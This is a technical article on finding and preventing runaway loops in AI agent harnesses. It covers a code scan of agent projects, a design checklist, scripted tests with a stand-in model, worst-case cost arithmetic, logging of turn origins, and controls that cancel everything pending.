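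Hou and colleagues' main example comes from bisheng, an open-source project. One of its functions calls a model from the Chinese company Moonshot and repeats the call as long as the model's answer ends with a tool request. Whenever the model requests a web search, the function adds the request and its result to the conversation before calling the model again. There is no maximum number of calls and no timeout. The function contains a `break` statement, but it exits only the inner loop that goes through the tool requests. A wrapper with "limit_check" in its name surrounds the outer function that starts the process, but not the repeated calls.

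### What the scan found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-SCAN on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub. The first five stages produced 340 candidates, which GPT-5.5 cut to 74 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed each report separately, and the team confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The other six reports were false positives because a limit that was hard to find, such as a framework's default of three iterations, did cover the path.

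The last column of this table suggests a limit for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Cases | Projects | Limit that would cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 | A cap on all retries of the same step |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 | A cap on model calls per turn |
| Conversations between agents | 14 | 13 | A cap on messages in the whole conversation |
| Workflow loops | 9 | 8 | A cap on steps in the whole workflow |
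| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 | A count passed along with each message |
| Delegation or evaluation cycles | 5 | 4 | A cap on the outer cycle |

A retry loop in a project called LiteRAG requests a plan from a model until the program can parse the answer. The code discards the parsing errors, so a model that keeps making the same formatting mistake gets the same request indefinitely. An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar fault. When the model returns an empty answer, the code adds "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tries again, so each failure also makes the next call longer.

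The researchers also classified the causes of the 68 confirmed cases, and a case can have more than one. All 68 lacked a strong limit, but this explains little because it was a condition for confirming them. Tool results controlled the retries in 28 cases, the model's output controlled the ending in 26, and the path had no proper exit in 23.

Many of these loops probably run inside a single turn. Retries and tool calls within a turn account for nearly half the cases, so they seem the best place for a developer to look first.

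### What a scan of the code can't show

The precision figure measures how many reports were right, not how many failures IAL-SCAN missed. To look for missed failures, Hou and colleagues ran Codex and a simpler file-by-file prompt on 264 of the projects and found seven more. But they chose those 264 because IAL-SCAN had already found candidates there, and they didn't run the same check on the other 6,285.

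The last stage's results also vary between runs. In three runs on the same candidates, IAL-SCAN covered 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. Developers who use a tool like this should keep the full candidate list rather than rely on one filtered result.

IAL-SCAN's limited support for custom schedulers matters more for these agents, because a scheduler often starts their next turn. The tool also works only on Python projects built with the eight frameworks. For other projects, a coding agent can do an initial check. Codex found 50 of the 68 confirmed failures, although it hit a time or error limit in 75 of the 264 projects.

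Some loops appear only when the agent runs. A user on OpenAI's forum describes one in *Codex agent stuck in infinite read/search loop ("Context automatically compacted") on macOS*. The agent read files until the harness compressed its context, then lost track of what it had done and read the same files again. This went on for more than three hours. The code for each step may have been fine. Hou and colleagues deliberately exclude loops like this, in which the agent makes no progress but the code doesn't show why.

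*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports, describes a similar cycle. An edit fails because the text to replace isn't in the file. The agent then rereads the file and retries the same edit until it hits an iteration limit or the user closes the session. Retry loops were much more common in the study's two command-line products than in its two frameworks. IAL-SCAN examines applications built on frameworks, so such loops may be rarer in the code it examines.

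The scan also does not measure how often agents run out of control in use. The researchers confirmed the failures in the 47 projects, about 0.7% of those scanned, by reading code. A faulty code path may never run, and an agent in a project without one can still repeat useless work until it reaches a very high limit.

### A checklist for the design

*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) offers a checklist for reviewing a loop before anyone runs it. The table applies the checklist to the hypothetical pull request.

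| Part | Question | Answer for the pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Does the result of one turn change the next action? | Yes, because different test failures need different fixes |
| Goal and check | How reliable is the check, and if a model is the judge, what supports its judgement? | The test suite decides |
| Architecture | If a model judges the work, is it separate from the one that did it? | No model judge is needed |
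| Stopping | Does every ending have a name, and does the loop handle lack of progress and an exhausted budget? | Passed, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or out of budget |
| Memory | Does the agent maintain a useful record, or only accumulate text? | A short file lists the fixes it has tried |

Checking first whether the result of one run affects the next can save the most work. If it doesn't, Macedo recommends a plain scheduled task instead of a loop. For nested loops, Macedo recommends a ceiling that accounts for how their runs multiply, and forbids an inner loop from starting the loop that called it.

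Macedo makes no empirical claim for the checklist, so there is no evidence yet that loops that pass it run away less often. The paper includes a hand classification of 50 loops from a public catalogue. In 74% of them, the designer had named the possible endings. Only 22% started automatically, so the catalogue provides little evidence about loops that run without anyone present.

The checklist helps developers find missing decisions, but it doesn't test what the limits cover. A developer could answer all five questions well and still have a counter that resets to zero at every restart.

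### Testing with a model that never finishes

The most direct test is to make the agent try to run forever. This needs a stand-in model, a small program that returns scripted replies. It costs nothing to run and can be scripted to keep starting new turns for as long as the test requires. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) combines such scripts with a fake clock, so that minutes of waiting take milliseconds.

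The procedure has six steps:

1. **List every trigger.** The developer should search the code for everything that can start or continue a turn, since the documentation may leave some out. Joshi warns that even one path that skips the counter can keep a turn from ever reaching its limit.
2. **Write a script for each trigger that never finishes.** For a goal, the judge always answers "not yet met". For a background job, each turn starts another job.
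3. **Fire the trigger more often than the limit allows.** With a limit of 12, twenty times is enough.
4. **Check which limit stopped the agent, and at what count.** If a timeout stopped it at turn nine, the test hasn't shown that the wake-up counter works.
5. **Remove the limit in a throwaway copy and run the test again.** It should now fail.
6. **Repeat the test with interruptions,** such as a restart or a message from the developer.

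In outline, the test for finished jobs looks like this:

```
limit = 12
model = script that always starts another test run
send "get the tests passing" as the developer

repeat 20 times:
    move the fake clock forward 12 minutes
    deliver "tests failed"

check: 12 self-started turns
check: reason for stopping is "wake-up counter"
check: the developer received one notice
```

The test needs its own timeout, because it may never finish if the agent has no limit. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced a count read from saved records with one held in memory, the test of a restarted run went on forever instead of failing.

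A developer who can't change the harness can often replace the model by pointing the harness at a local server. If that isn't possible, a reasonable substitute is to set the limit to 2 and give a cheap model an impossible task.

An explicit expected result matters because most agent bugs don't cause crashes. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) found that only 5.5% of the sampled bugs in agent frameworks did, compared with 51.4% in deep-learning frameworks. A test that only checks for crashes would pass even if the agent ran all night.

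The next table gives the expected results for a wake-up limit of 12.

| Trigger and script | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A timer fires 20 times, and the model answers "still working" | 12 turns, then a hold | A 13th turn starts |
| Each turn starts a job that finishes at once | 12 turns, then a hold | The job's result resets the count |
| The judge always returns "not yet met" | 12 turns, then a hold | The continuation prompt counts as a person's message |
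| Two agents answer every message with a question | Each stops after at most 12 self-started turns | The exchange continues past 24 turns |
| The agent's own comment comes back as an outside event | 12 turns, then a hold | The event counts as a message from the developer |
| All five kinds of trigger fire in rotation | 12 turns in total | Each kind gets its own 12 |
| The developer sends 20 messages | 20 turns, with the count at zero | The harness blocks the developer |

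The rotation test is easy to forget, but it catches a fault that the separate tests can't. If the harness keeps separate counters for timers and finished jobs, each counter passes its own test.

### Repeating the tests with interruptions

The interruption tests start after seven self-started turns, so that a wrong reset is easy to see.

| Interruption | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
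| Kill the harness during the eighth turn and restart it | The count is 8, and four more turns can start | The agent gets 12 more turns |
| Close the session and resume it | The count is still 7, and cancelled timers stay cancelled | The count is zero, or every missed wake-up starts a turn |
| Send a message during the eighth turn | The message starts the next turn and resets the count once | A waiting trigger goes first, or the message arrives twice |
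| Let a sub-agent return its result | The result starts a turn and raises the count to 8 | The count stays at 7 or returns to zero |
| Have a turn request four sub-agents when the limit is three | The harness refuses the fourth | The fourth starts, or the refused request waits and starts later |
| Have a sub-agent request one of its own | The harness refuses | A second generation appears |

The stand-in should repeat a refused request, because a real model may do the same. The cap on calls per turn should then end the turn. For queued messages, Joshi suggests a harder version of the test, which sends three messages during a turn, kills the program, and checks that each message arrives once and in order after the restart.

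The fake clock should also pass through a daylight-saving change. On March 8, 2026, the change skipped an hour in which some users had scheduled tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Desktop app unresponsive* (2026), the app couldn't work out when those tasks were due and got stuck in an infinite loop. The loop was in the scheduler, so a limit on the agent's turns couldn't have stopped it.

Scripted tests can't show whether a safeguard helps a real agent. *Mingbird* (2026), which describes a harness with 628 tests and no live model in any of them, acknowledges this limitation. A no-progress check might trigger as designed and still stop mostly useful work, so a few runs with a real model are worth the cost.

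The tests also have to run the harness the way people use it. Joshi's harness had two modes, but the default test command covered only one. In the other, 32 recorded results and six test files were failing unnoticed. Joshi later checked the harness against a list of 30 requirements and found that 14 didn't hold, although the project had 1,126 test files.

### Adding up the worst case

Once each limit works, the developer can calculate what they allow together. Suppose the pull-request agent may take at most 12 consecutive self-started turns. Each can start at most three sub-agents, which can't start others or begin new turns themselves. Counting each turn and each sub-agent as one agent run, the worst case before a person must act is:

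12 + 12 × 3 = 48 agent runs

At the $0.30 per run assumed earlier, these 48 runs cost $14.40. A sub-agent's result may wake the parent, but that turn counts as one of the 12, so it doesn't raise the total. The developer's original message also starts a turn. That turn and its three sub-agents bring the total to 52 runs.

The next table shows how one mistake changes the 48. The overnight figures cover the 15 hours from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m.

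| Change | Worst case | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All limits work | 48 | $14.40 |
| The harness restarts once and loses the count | 96 | $28.80 |
| Sub-agents can each start three more, for one extra generation | 156 | $46.80 |
| Each of the five kinds of trigger has its own counter | 240 | $72.00 |
| Nothing limits self-started turns, and a test result arrives every 12 minutes | 300 overnight | $90.00 |
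| Each sub-agent can take 12 self-started turns of its own | 480 | $144.00 |
| Nothing limits sub-agents, but a turn can make 50 model calls and start one sub-agent per call | 612 | $183.60 |
| Sub-agent results reset the count, and each round takes five minutes | 720 overnight | $216.00 |

Resetting the wake-up counter wrongly is the most expensive mistake in the table, but a simple test with a timer would miss it because the counter is still there. Two of the totals have no real maximum, because the agent would keep running after 9 a.m. if nobody came back.

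The calculation works only if the developer includes every layer that can repeat work, because the layers' limits multiply. Joshi's harness tried each request three times within each of six rounds, so an overloaded service received 18 requests.

Bhardwaj and colleagues give a formula for workflows in which a failed step can send work back to an earlier one. If the steps may make m₁, m₂ and so on up to mₙ attempts, and the workflow may send work back R times, the total number of attempts is at most:

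(R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + ... + mₙ)

For three steps with four attempts each and R = 2, the maximum is 36. The proof requires a single R for the whole workflow. If each step had its own allowance for sending work back, two steps could restart each other forever without either using up its allowance.

Such a total doesn't show whether the work is safe. If each of the 48 runs can send an email, the worst case includes at least 48 emails, so emails need their own limit.

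### What to log and show

The tests need a record of why each turn began and ended, and so does a developer who finds an agent still working in the morning. The harness should write this record itself. For each turn, it should log:

- **The origin:** the kind of trigger, and the ID of the earlier turn that caused it if there was one.
- **The count:** its value before and after the turn, and the limit.
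- **The next wake-up:** its time, its purpose and when it expires.
- **The reason for stopping:** success, an error, a person's action or the name of the limit.

A prompt's origin also affects permissions. For scheduled tasks that run on its servers, Anthropic specifies that the scheduled prompt isn't live user input and can't count as approval. If a log labeled every prompt "user", someone reading it couldn't tell scheduled prompts from live input.

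The developer doesn't need the whole log on screen. For the pull request, a short status would be enough:

```
Self-started turn 7 of 12 since your message at 6:00 p.m.
Started by: failed test result
Next wake-up: 7:36 p.m., to read the new test result
Sub-agents running: 2 of 3
[Cancel everything]
```

The displayed numbers have to match the limits that apply, or people who rely on them can misjudge what the agent is doing. During the 18 requests in Joshi's test, the chat never showed more than "2 of 10" because the counter restarted each round. It also showed a stopping time about five minutes later than the actual one.

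The status should also show when a limit is off. According to Bernstein's *Orchestrator hardening primitives*, the supervisor program's default budget is 0.0, which means unlimited. Someone who sees "$0.00" could easily think that no spending is allowed. Bernstein makes the total spent and the remaining budget available to monitoring software, and warns at 80% and 95% of the budget before it stops the run.

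In *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, Doom666 reports losing a whole weekly allowance to one session and asks for an early warning when a single task uses an unusually large amount of the allowance. This is one person's account, but the request is reasonable, and the warning would not require judging whether the agent is making progress.

### Cancelling everything that is pending

If a timer is set to start another turn in ten minutes, stopping the current turn won't keep the agent stopped. A single control should first block new starts, because a job that finishes during the cancellation could otherwise wake the agent again. It should then stop the running turn, its sub-agents and background commands, and after that remove all scheduled wake-ups, queued triggers, active goals and waiting retries.

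Existing controls often cover only part of this. In Codex, `/goal` shows a goal's status and `/goal clear` removes the goal, but a developer should still test whether clearing it also stops its background commands and sub-agents. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to list or cancel scheduled tasks. This is convenient, but a control that works without the model is safer when the model is causing the problem.

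The control should also run separately from the loop it has to stop. Bernstein checks deadlines once per cycle of its main loop, so a task that blocks the loop also delays the check. It would also delay a cancel button that depended on the same cycle.

A good test starts a command that waits 30 seconds and then creates a file. The developer cancels after four seconds and looks for the file a minute later. In Joshi's version of this test, the harness immediately reported the command as aborted, but the command still completed its action in all three attempts.

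The developer should then restart the harness and move the fake clock forward by a week, which is long enough for any leftover wake-up in a Claude Code-style loop to fire or expire. No turn should start. If one does, its logged origin shows which trigger the cancel control failed to stop.
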